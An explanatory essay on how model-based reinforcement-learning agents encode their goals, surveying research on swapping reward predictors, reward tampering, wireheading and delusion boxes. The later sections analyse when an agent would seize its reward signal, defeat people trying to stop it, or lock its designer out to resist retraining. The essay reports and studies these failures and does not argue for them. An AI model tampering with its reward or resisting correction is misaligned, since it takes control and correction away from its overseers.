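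The researchers then discarded the reward predictor, actor and critic, kept the world model and stored experience, and gave the agent 500,000 Craftax steps with reward. The best agent scored 15.8. An agent trained from scratch scored 5.9 and needed about 3.1 million steps to catch up. These counts exclude the 5 million steps of exploration, so the method saves steps overall only when several tasks share one world model. In a simulated kitchen, none of the 24 methods produced an agent that could open the hinged cabinet. A new reward predictor can make an open cabinet the agent's goal without teaching it how to open one.

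In *InDRiVE*, Khanzada and Kwon (2025) kept the world model frozen when they introduced a reward. Their agent first explored a simulated town for 500,000 steps, guided only by disagreement. It then had 10,000 steps to learn a reward predictor, a policy and a value function for one of two tasks. The reward function set a target speed of 5 metres per second and a collision penalty of 30 for lane following, and 3 metres per second and 80 for collision avoidance. Two reward predictors with different priorities therefore used the same world model. Khanzada and Kwon report robust collision avoidance in a town where the agent had not trained. The reward also depended on progress along a route that the agent could not see, so the predictor had to estimate this part from the camera view.

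An agent can also keep its reward predictor and replace part of its world model. In *Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots* (2026), a robot whose dynamics have changed retrains only the part of its world model that predicts the results of its actions. The encoder and the reward predictor stay frozen, so the robot can relearn how to reach its ends without receiving any reward. Because the encoder is frozen, the predictor still assigns the same rewards to the same situations.

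### A goal supplied as a picture

Some planners have no reward predictor to replace. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes V-JEPA 2-AC, a model that learned from about 62 hours of video of a robot arm, together with the arm's movements. The recordings had no labels for reward, task or success. At run time, a person gives the planner a photograph of the result they want. The planner encodes it, imagines the outcomes of many action sequences, and chooses the sequence that minimises

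distance = |imagined code after T steps − code of the goal picture|

The vertical bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences between the two codes. The arm carries out the first action, takes a new image and plans again. In ten trials per task in each of two laboratories, the arm reached the target position every time, grasped a cup in 65% of trials, and picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80%.

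By both tests, the picture fixes the end. The planner compares futures by their distance from it, and a different picture redirects the arm at once, with no retraining. But the encoder affects which outcomes count as close to the picture. A photograph of a coin in the agent's hand also shows the lamp, the floor and the light from the window, and the encoder determines how much a mismatch in each adds to the distance. The formula uses only the last imagined state, so knocking something over on the way adds to the distance only if the damage is still visible at the end. Minimizing the distance also doesn't always give the right action. In one reaching task, the movement with the lowest distance was about half as long as the correct one.

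For picking up and placing an object, people supply three pictures: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the object in place. The planner works towards the first for four steps, the second for ten and the third for four. The person wants the grasp only as a means to the placement, but the planner has no other goal during the first four steps, so the grasp is its final end for that time. Logs are likewise Dreamer 4's final end during the first task on its list.

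It is simpler to say that the person supplies the planner's end, and that the planner has it only while it uses the picture, than to say that the planner has a single permanent end of matching whatever picture it receives, where each picture only specifies what this requires. A person who wanted above all to carry out orders would ask for one when none came. V-JEPA 2-AC does not seek a new picture, because no imagined future scores better for containing one. Without a picture it cannot rank futures at all, much like a new Dreamer agent whose predictor outputs zero for everything.

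In an intermediate design, a learned reward predictor takes the goal as an input. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) includes language models that take a description of the goal and the steps so far, and output a reward. Changing either the description or the network's weights redirects a planner that uses such a predictor, because the weights determine which situations satisfy a given description. The description and the weights therefore encode the end together.

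### Setting the coin's reward to zero

Suppose an engineer sets the predicted reward for the coin to 0 and changes nothing else. With a faithful model of the two-room building, going is now worth 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0 and staying is worth 0.5, so the planner stays. The twin model, which has the right values but puts the coin's reward on the move to room B, responds differently.

| Where "go" leads in the model | Reward for "go" | Worth of going before the change | Worth of going after it |
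|---|---|---|---|
| Room B | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Room B half the time, otherwise the end | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| The end (the twin) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The twin still goes because none of its rollouts from room A contains a coin, so the coin's predicted reward never enters the comparison. Its end was already encoded in the transition and the reward of an earlier step. If the agent starts in room B, the same change does remove its interest in the coin, so the engineer has redirected it only in that room. The agent with the model in the middle row stays, but by a narrow margin. In general, the agent still goes whenever its model assigns more than 0.5 to the move itself.

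Even when the world model predicts transitions correctly, replacing the reward predictor may not have the intended effect. The shaped predictor that Li and colleagues use in SLOPE already outputs 0 for taking the coin and −0.4 for staying, so setting the coin's output to 0 changes nothing, and the agent still goes. To devalue the coin, the engineer would have to lower its output by 1. Going would then be worth 0.9 × −1 = −0.9, and the agent would stay.

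A model much like the twin can arise through ordinary learning. In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) tested a table-based agent whose model predicts the state after two steps and the discounted reward along the way, given the first action and the agent's usual behaviour. If this agent always takes the coin, its entry for "go" is a reward of 0.9 followed by the end of the episode, exactly as in the twin. That entry doesn't change when the agent learns in room B that the coin has become worthless.

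The researchers ran the equivalent experiment in a grid with two exits. The first exit gave a reward of 4 and the second gave 2. They then cut the first exit's reward to 1 and let the agent learn only in a small area around that exit, which it could not leave. To adapt, the agent had to infer that it should now head for the second exit from everywhere else in the grid. An agent with a one-step model that kept updating the values of states all over the grid did so. The agent with the two-step model did not, and mostly moved back and forth without reaching either exit.

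MuZero's reward loss also trains its world model, so agents trained on different rewards won't have exactly the same world model. Researchers often deliberately fit models to reward or value, because more accurate predictions of the world often fail to bring higher returns. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) reviews 46 papers on this problem and identifies value equivalence as the most common remedy. A model fitted this way may suit its own task better, but it keeps less information that a new reward predictor could use.

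*Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) proposes that in living things the description of the world and the goal arise together. Someone who only wants to reach the park can treat all the routes there as the same. If they also want coffee, they have to distinguish the routes that pass a café. On this view, removing the goal would also change the description.

If a latent state merges routes that have a café with routes that don't, as a state shaped by reward and value might, no new predictor could make the agent prefer the café, because both kinds of route would have the same code. Plan2Explore's latent states must retain enough information to reconstruct the camera image, so they are likely to retain the café whether or not anyone has asked for coffee. How far the agent's goal can be separated from its description of the world therefore depends on how the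 designers train the latent state. Amir and colleagues offer their theory mainly as an account of animals and people, whose states no designer fixes in advance.

### The value function and the actor

Replacing the reward predictor leaves the old value function in place, even if the world model is accurate. Suppose MuZero's value function still gives room B a value of 1 after the engineer has set the coin's reward to 0. The first simulation through "go" stops on arrival in B and returns 0.9. The second reaches the coin and returns 0, lowering the average to 0.45, so staying now looks better. Search corrects the old value here because the coin is only two steps away. If the coin were too far away for the search to reach, every simulation would end on an outdated value, and the agent would keep heading for the coin.

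van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, devised the experiment with two exits, adapting methods that neuroscientists use to tell planning from habit in people and animals. An agent with a table for a model, which recalculated all its values after each step, switched to the better exit immediately. MuZero failed to switch on a version of Mountain Car, a simple task of driving a car out of a valley. Wan and colleagues attribute this partly to MuZero updating its value function only for states that it actually visits. They also found that PlaNet and DreamerV2, the previous generation of Dreamer, adapted poorly on a reaching task with two targets.

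In these experiments, the researchers changed the environment's reward and left each agent to correct its own predictor, so a failure could come from the predictor as well as from the value function. Old data caused much of Dreamer's trouble. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) introduces a buffer that drops old observations from the same neighbourhood when a new one arrives and keeps the rest. Records of a coin that used to give a reward of 1 then no longer outnumber records of the same coin giving nothing, and the model stays accurate about the other rooms. With this change, PlaNet and DreamerV2 did redirect their behaviour.

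After the reward predictor is replaced, the value function, or critic, keeps the old end only temporarily if training continues. Predicted rewards supply about 3% of a steady return in Dreamer's rollouts, so a critic that fitted its targets perfectly would need 22 passes to lose half of its old value. The critic does not change the predictor in the same way. If an engineer overwrote the critic and kept the predictor, training would bring the critic back into line with the predictor.

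Along with its old ends, an actor may hold habits that are useful for a new task. *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2022) let agents explore without task reward, then tested which parts were worth keeping for a new task. Keeping the world model helped most. Keeping the critic was consistently worse than starting a new one, because its values came from the exploration reward. Keeping the actor helped on walking tasks, where reward changes with every movement, but hurt on robot-arm tasks, where the agent earned reward only near a target, probably because the actor had learned to keep moving away from its starting position. With these choices and a planner that searched at every step, the agent reached 94% of the reference score after 100,000 frames with reward, compared with 28% for DreamerV2 trained from scratch on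 the same number of frames.

They also skipped the retraining in one test and planned directly with a reward predictor learned beforehand. This beat the agent trained from scratch but fell well short of an agent that could keep learning about the task. Keller and colleagues found that a freshly trained actor can also hinder later learning. Up to 50,000 updates in a fixed Craftax model improved the actor's immediate score but made it worse at learning from new experience afterwards. By 500,000 updates, the immediate gain had stopped growing and the harm to later learning was severe. The reward was the same throughout, so the actor had become stuck in one way of getting it and had not acquired a different end.

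An agent can avoid relearning its values when rewards change if it stores a quantity that does not depend on reward. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes methods that learn such a quantity for each of many policies, then use it to compute the policy's value once someone supplies a reward function. One example is how often the policy will take each step, with later steps discounted. In the two-room building, the policy of fetching the coin takes "go" once and the coin 0.9 times, and the policy of staying takes "stay" once. With the original rewards, the two policies are worth 0.9 and 0.5. If the coin's reward drops to 0, the same counts give 0 and 0.5, so the agent stays without retraining. This works for every reward function only if the agent has counts for a policy that is best under each one.

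## What an agent that models its own reward signal would pursue

In all these experiments, people changed the reward and the agent could only adapt. An agent that acts in the physical world might be able to change it too, because the sensors, wires and programs that deliver its reward are part of that world. If its world model covers them, its imagined rollouts can include tampering with them, and its reward predictor has to output a predicted reward for that tampering.

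### The coin and the counter

Suppose a counter hangs on the wall of room B. It rises by 1 when the agent takes the coin and by 0.5 when the agent stays in room A, and a wire sends each rise to the agent as its reward signal. The agent could also turn the counter up by 1 by hand without ending the episode, but it has never done so.

Two reward predictors fit everything that has happened so far. One predicts reward when the agent takes the coin or stays in room A, and the other predicts reward whenever the counter rises.

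| Action | Coin predictor | Counter predictor | Reward signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in room A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Go to room B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Take the coin | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Turn the counter by hand | 0 | 1 | 1 |

An agent with the coin predictor goes to room B and takes the coin, for a return of 0.9. An agent with the counter predictor goes to room B and turns the counter at every step from then on. Its return is 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 starting from room B, or 9 starting from room A.

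The designer's reward function gives 0 for turning the counter, but the signal is 1, so the coin predictor matches the reward function and the counter predictor matches the signal. An ordinary prediction error tends to shrink once the agent acts on it and gets less reward than predicted, but acting on the counter predictor brings exactly the reward it predicted.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two ways an agent can tamper with its reward. It can change the rule that computes the reward or the number that the rule outputs. It can also feed the rule false information. A self-driving car would do this if it exploited a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to be at its destination.

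### The delusion box

Wireheading is an older word for seizing control of the reward signal. It comes from a 1954 experiment in which rats pressed a button to stimulate the pleasure centre of their own brains until they forgot to eat.

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau studied the problem in agents modelled on AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power. They gave each agent a "delusion box" that could intercept any observation from the world and replace it with one the agent chose.

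Their reinforcement-learning agent maximises the reward signal, which lies between 0 and 1, so it would program the box to send a constant 1. Let p be the probability that the agent gives to the box's existence, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least p per step. Not using it is worth at most p × r̄ + (1 − p), because even in a world without a box the reward cannot exceed 1. The agent therefore uses the box once

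p > 1 / (2 − r̄).

With an average reward of 0.5, it needs to be about 67% sure that the box exists, and it can become surer by exploring.

Ring and Orseau argue that an agent whose goal is defined by its observations would also use the box, to show itself the shortest sequence of observations that counts as success. An agent that wants to predict its observations would use the box to make them predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge would not use the box constantly, since it learns nothing from observations it made up.

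The reinforcement-learning agent has to falsify only its reward, so its other observations stay accurate. Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's program. In the special case they analysed, the best reinforcement-learning agent behaved exactly like an agent whose only goal was to keep its program intact, because the delusion box already gave it the highest possible reward and only the loss of its program could interrupt that.

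But Ring and Orseau define this agent as one that maximises the signal, which in the building amounts to giving it the counter predictor from the start. They show what follows from wanting the signal, but leave open whether an agent trained on coins would come to want it.

### Whether an agent would test the counter

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) tries to work out what an idealised agent would pursue if it learned its goal from what it observes. Suppose people send the agent a large reward when something in the world pleases them, and leave it to work out what that was. The agent may conclude that they were pleased by sending the reward itself, and no observation can refute this.

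In the building, turning the counter once could refute the hypothesis that only the coin and staying bring reward, but no observation could refute the hypothesis that the goal is whatever number arrives, because every reward the agent observes is a number that arrived. Even if the designer noticed the tampering and cut the signal to 0, that would fit the second hypothesis.

The conclusion that such an agent would seize its signal depends on six assumptions.

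1. The agent thinks of the counter as a possible source of reward. Dreamer and MuZero each learn a single reward predictor and do not keep rival explanations of the data. If the counter is out of view, their latent states may not represent it at all. A much more capable agent, which knew how computers work, would probably think of it.
2. The agent sees the value of finding out, and acts on it. Dreamer and MuZero never give up reward to check a prediction. An agent that does check needs very little suspicion. If it turns the counter once, and takes the coin if nothing happens, its expected return in room B is 10q + 0.9(1 − q), where q is the probability that the counter is what matters. This exceeds the coin's 1 once q is above about 1.1%. An agent that merely averages the two explanations, with no interest in checking, turns the counter once q exceeds 10%.
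3. The agent has no strong initial leaning towards the coin. The past data cannot settle this, because both predictors fit them equally well, so it depends on how the agent's network generalises. A camera image in which the coin is large and the counter is a few pixels might favour the coin. This is the most doubtful of the six.
4. The test is cheap. It is in the building, where turning the counter before taking the coin costs one step's discount, or 0.1. It would be expensive if a failed attempt led the designer to switch the agent off.
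5. Some available action reaches the reward process. An agent that plays a board game can usually do nothing except move pieces. But Everitt and colleagues describe a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent could use it to set its own score.
6. The agent can defeat people who try to stop it. Cohen and colleagues assume that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably beat a less than perfect opponent in any game that it is possible to win. This is far beyond Dreamer and MuZero, and people can make the game harder by isolating the reward process. Everitt and colleagues doubt that isolation would keep working as agents become more capable.

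If all six assumptions hold, the agent still has reason to act after it takes over the signal, because it can always make an interruption a little less likely. Cohen and colleagues expect it to compete with people for resources such as energy. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter argue that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

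### Scoring signals, observations or modelled states

Several proposals try to prevent tampering by changing what the agent uses to score a future. *Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) replaces reward with a set of candidate utility functions. The agent gives each one a probability, which it updates with experience, and scores a possible future by the utility functions that would be probable if that future came about. A forum post, *Value learners & wireheading*, illustrates the idea with a drone delivering a sandwich to someone who is either at home or at work. When the drone learns where the person is, it should start to prefer delivering there.

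Such an agent does not value a rising counter in itself, but it may be able to influence what it learns. Suppose it thinks its designer is equally likely to want coins or lamps, and it could collect one coin or ten lamps. If it asks and gets an honest answer, it scores 1 or 10, for an average of 5.5. If it can pressure the designer into saying "lamps", and its rule for updating accepts any answer as final, it scores 10.

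The incentive disappears if the agent treats the answer as evidence about a fact it cannot change. A forced answer would give it no evidence, so it would still be unsure. Collecting lamps would then be worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, and asking honestly would be better. De Font-Reaulx's evidentialism implies for the same reason that a rational agent would not wirehead. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, works out when agents have reason to manipulate how they learn their values, and gives an example of an "indifferent" agent that has none.

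In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) starts from how people avoid the problem. He cannot see his dogs but believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares about their actual happiness, so he would gain nothing from a false view of contented dogs. He therefore proposes that an agent first infer a model of the world from its experience and then compute utility from the states of that model.

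In the paper's main example, the world has three on/off variables, and the agent can observe two of them. The agent scores 1 at each step if its action matches the third. The variables follow a fixed pattern, but at each step there is a 1% chance that one of them takes the opposite value. A delusion box lets the agent overwrite both observations.

An agent that keeps watching can infer the hidden variable exactly. If it blinds itself, its accuracy falls to 99% by the second blind step and then drifts towards 50% as undetected changes accumulate. The agent leaves the box alone because its model predicts this loss.

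The protection in this example would fail if the world were fully predictable, because an agent that had learned the pattern would lose nothing by blinding itself. The designer also has to write the utility function before the agent has a model, so the function has to describe what it refers to, such as "the variable that is not observed" or "John Smith's health". If nothing in the learned model fits the description, the agent fails or keeps looking. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard adds that a bad model causes simpler failures, giving the example that someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may be shot while drying their hair.

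Everitt and colleagues consider an agent that can run its reward function on imagined states and can also alter that function. Write r₀ for the reward function now, r₁ for the one in force after the next step, and so on. An agent that maximises the signal scores a future as

r₁(s₁) + r₂(s₂) + r₃(s₃) + …

and it can raise the total by changing the later functions. Everitt and colleagues favour a proposal that Schmidhuber made in 2007, which scores the same future as

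r₀(s₁) + r₀(s₂) + r₀(s₃) + …

The agent now evaluates every state with r₀, so changing its reward function to always output the maximum does not in itself raise the value it assigns to a future.

This works only if r₀ takes states of the world as its input and ignores the reward process. An agent that scored futures with its current predictor of the counter would still turn the counter. Everitt and colleagues also assume that nobody else can read the agent's reward function. If others could read it, the agent might change it to convince them that it would cooperate.

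| What the agent scores | An agent that does so | Would it turn the counter? | Would it hold a picture of coins in front of its camera? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward signal | The reinforcement-learning agent of Ring and Orseau | Yes | Only if the picture raised the signal |
| Observations | Their goal-seeking agent | Only if its goal is to see the counter rise | Yes, if its goal is to see coins |
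| Modelled states | The agent of Hibbard | No, if the utility function refers to the coin | No, if its model distinguishes a picture from a coin |

Dreamer and MuZero belong in the last row because their reward predictors score latent states. A latent state can represent either the coin or the counter, since both are part of the world. The predictor can therefore base its scores on coins, but whether it does depends on training.

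Scoring internal states also carries the risk, which Millidge noted, that further learning changes how those states encode the agent's beliefs. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, the code for 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities changes from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9). If the scoring rule stays the same, the agent would then pursue the opposite of what it pursued before.

### What gets the credit when reward arrives

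Nobody chooses whether Dreamer or MuZero will pursue the coin or the counter when it is trained. On Byrnes's view, that depends on what the agent was thinking about when reward arrived, because the demon in his sketch makes whatever that was more desirable. It could be the coin, but if the agent knows it has a reward signal and is thinking about the signal, some of the credit goes to the signal.

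An agent usually attends to several things, so Byrnes expects any desire for its reward signal to be one of several desires. He compares such an agent to people, nearly all of whom want to feel good and also care about other things.

In later discussion, Byrnes suggested that agents tend to want noticeable things that have come just before reward. This favours the counter if the agent can see it, because the counter rises after the agent takes the coin and before the reward signal arrives. If the designer hides the counter behind a panel, the coin is the last thing the agent sees before the reward. Credit can also stop partway along the chain of causes that leads to reward. Byrnes's example is an agent that gets reward whenever someone presses a red button on a wall. The agent will probably want the button pressed, and may seize the button, but it need not want to open the wall and short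 the wire behind it.

One objection is that an agent would want the button itself pressed only within a narrow range of capability. A slightly simpler agent would be satisfied with a video of the button, and a slightly more capable one would trace the wire to its own reward circuit and want that activated instead. Byrnes replies that learning how the wire works doesn't give the agent a new desire. People can understand how an addictive drug acts on the brain and still not want to take it. An agent that wants the button pressed has a reason to leave the wire alone, since shorting it would make the agent care about something else.

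The coin predictor protects the agent only until the agent first turns the counter, perhaps because Dreamer's bonus for varied actions led it to. If the predictor then moves halfway towards the reward that arrived, its output for turning the counter rises from 0 to 0.5. Turning the counter forever is now worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5 in room B, against 1 for the coin, so the agent turns it again and the output climbs towards 1. Dreamer and MuZero cannot foresee this and avoid the first turn, because their imagined rollouts do not include changes to their own predictors.

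Byrnes therefore disagrees with Cohen and colleagues mainly about what kind of agent people will build. An agent that weighs explanations of its reward and aims at the best supported one can come to pursue the counter through reasoning alone, without ever touching it, while an agent that ranks plans by what it has learned to want usually has to come across it by accident first. Byrnes still thinks designers should take precautions, such as finding where the world model represents the reward signal and fixing that signal's desirability at neutral.

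### Heart rates and the "Era of Experience"

The difference between coin and counter matters in practice when designers base rewards on measurements of the real world. "Welcome to the Era of Experience", a 2025 preprint by the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton, proposes doing this and argues that agents will acquire superhuman abilities by learning mainly from their own experience. If a user asked to get fitter, a neural network might compute the reward from the user's heart rate, sleep and step count. The user's satisfaction would then adjust how the network combined those measurements.

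Byrnes replied that the proposal does not settle what the agent will want. The sensor readings measure the user's fitness, but an agent that wanted good readings might tamper with the sensors, and one that wanted the exercise itself might, in Byrnes's example, force the user to do endless cardio training.

Silver had suggested on a podcast that feedback would catch such problems, though he said much research remained to be done. In his account, a system told to make paperclips would notice that it was distressing people and change what it was optimising for. Byrnes answers that this helps only if the system has a good option to change to. If feedback sets the weights on 100 measurements, and every setting leads a capable agent to dangerous behaviour, adjusting the weights cannot make the agent safe.

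He adds that the agent judges a plan by what it has already learned, and the reward function responds only after the agent has carried the plan out. That is too late if the plan was to copy itself to another computer or edit its reward function.

The claim that every setting is dangerous rests on examples, and Byrnes thinks a safe reward function probably exists, although he says nobody has a plan for finding one. The point about timing is stronger, but it applies mainly to irreversible steps and to situations the agent deliberately avoids. Byrnes agrees that in other cases an agent that keeps learning will correct its expectations. His criticism also does not depend on wireheading, because an agent that never thinks about its reward signal could still want things that conflict with the user's interests.

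### Why an agent might resist retraining

An agent that ranks futures by its present predictor has no reason to seize a signal that the predictor ignores, but it may have a reason to protect the predictor. Suppose that the designer is about to retrain an agent that wants the coin, so that it will stay in room A in every later episode. The agent can spend the present episode locking the designer out, for a reward of 0. By its present predictor, and without discounting between episodes, its options over the next n episodes are worth:

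- allow the retraining: 0.9 + 0.5n
- lock the designer out: 0 + 0.9n

Locking the door is better if at least three more episodes will follow. The agent's goal is to collect coins, and a retrained agent would fetch fewer of them, so it needs no wish to survive or dislike of its designer to lock the door. Hibbard similarly finds that, under some common assumptions, an agent able to modify its own utility function would choose not to.

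An agent could interfere with its reward process to keep the ends it has, without wanting a higher signal. People do something similar when they take a drug such as disulfiram, which makes drinking alcohol unpleasant. Byrnes describes this as editing one's reward function to agree with one's present values. By contrast, an agent whose only end is the signal should welcome a more accurate predictor, since that would help it get more reward, and it would resist a designer who tried to cut off the signal.

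Everitt and colleagues show how an agent's design affects what it pursues, using a grid that contains rocks and diamonds. The user wants diamonds in a goal area, but the agent's reward function at first rewards rocks. Passing the user corrects the reward function. The agent can also change the rewards for rocks and diamonds itself by walking onto certain squares.

| How the agent scores the future | What it does |
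|---|---|
| By whichever reward function is in force at each later step | Makes both rocks and diamonds rewarding, and collects both |
| By its present reward function, taking into account that a correction would change its later actions | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| By its present reward function, as if it would go on following that function | Does not avoid the user, and collects diamonds once corrected |
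| By its estimate of what the user intends | Goes to the user at once, then collects diamonds |

The agents in the middle two rows start with the same reward function, but only the one that predicts how a correction would change its later behaviour resists correction. Dreamer and MuZero resemble the other agent, because they use their current reward predictor at every step of a rollout. Such an agent is open to correction, but it also doesn't guard its reward function against accidental changes. A planner whose world model included its own training would have the information it needed to resist correction.

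An agent that is uncertain about its ends has a positive reason to accept correction, because the user's correction is useful evidence about what those ends are (last row of the table). This protection is only as good as the agent's assumptions about the user. If the agent wrongly judges a correction to be uninformative, it will ignore it. An agent can also go too far in seeking evidence, and Everitt and colleagues mention one that forcibly interrogates the user about their preferences.

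Byrnes expects that an agent that is sure of its desires will, by default, sabotage attempts to correct them. A desire to be corrected could offset this. People often don't mind if their tastes change, say from chocolate to strawberry ice cream, but they would fight a change that made them stop loving their children. If training happened to assign credit to the idea of being corrected, or engineers found that idea in the world model and made it highly desirable, the agent might want its designers to keep editing it.

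In the example of the locked door, such a desire would have to outweigh the coins the agent expects to lose. With ten episodes to come, locking the door is worth 9 and allowing the retraining is worth 5.9, so the predictor would have to give the retraining itself a reward of more than 3.1. With a hundred episodes to come, that reward would have to be more than 39.1.
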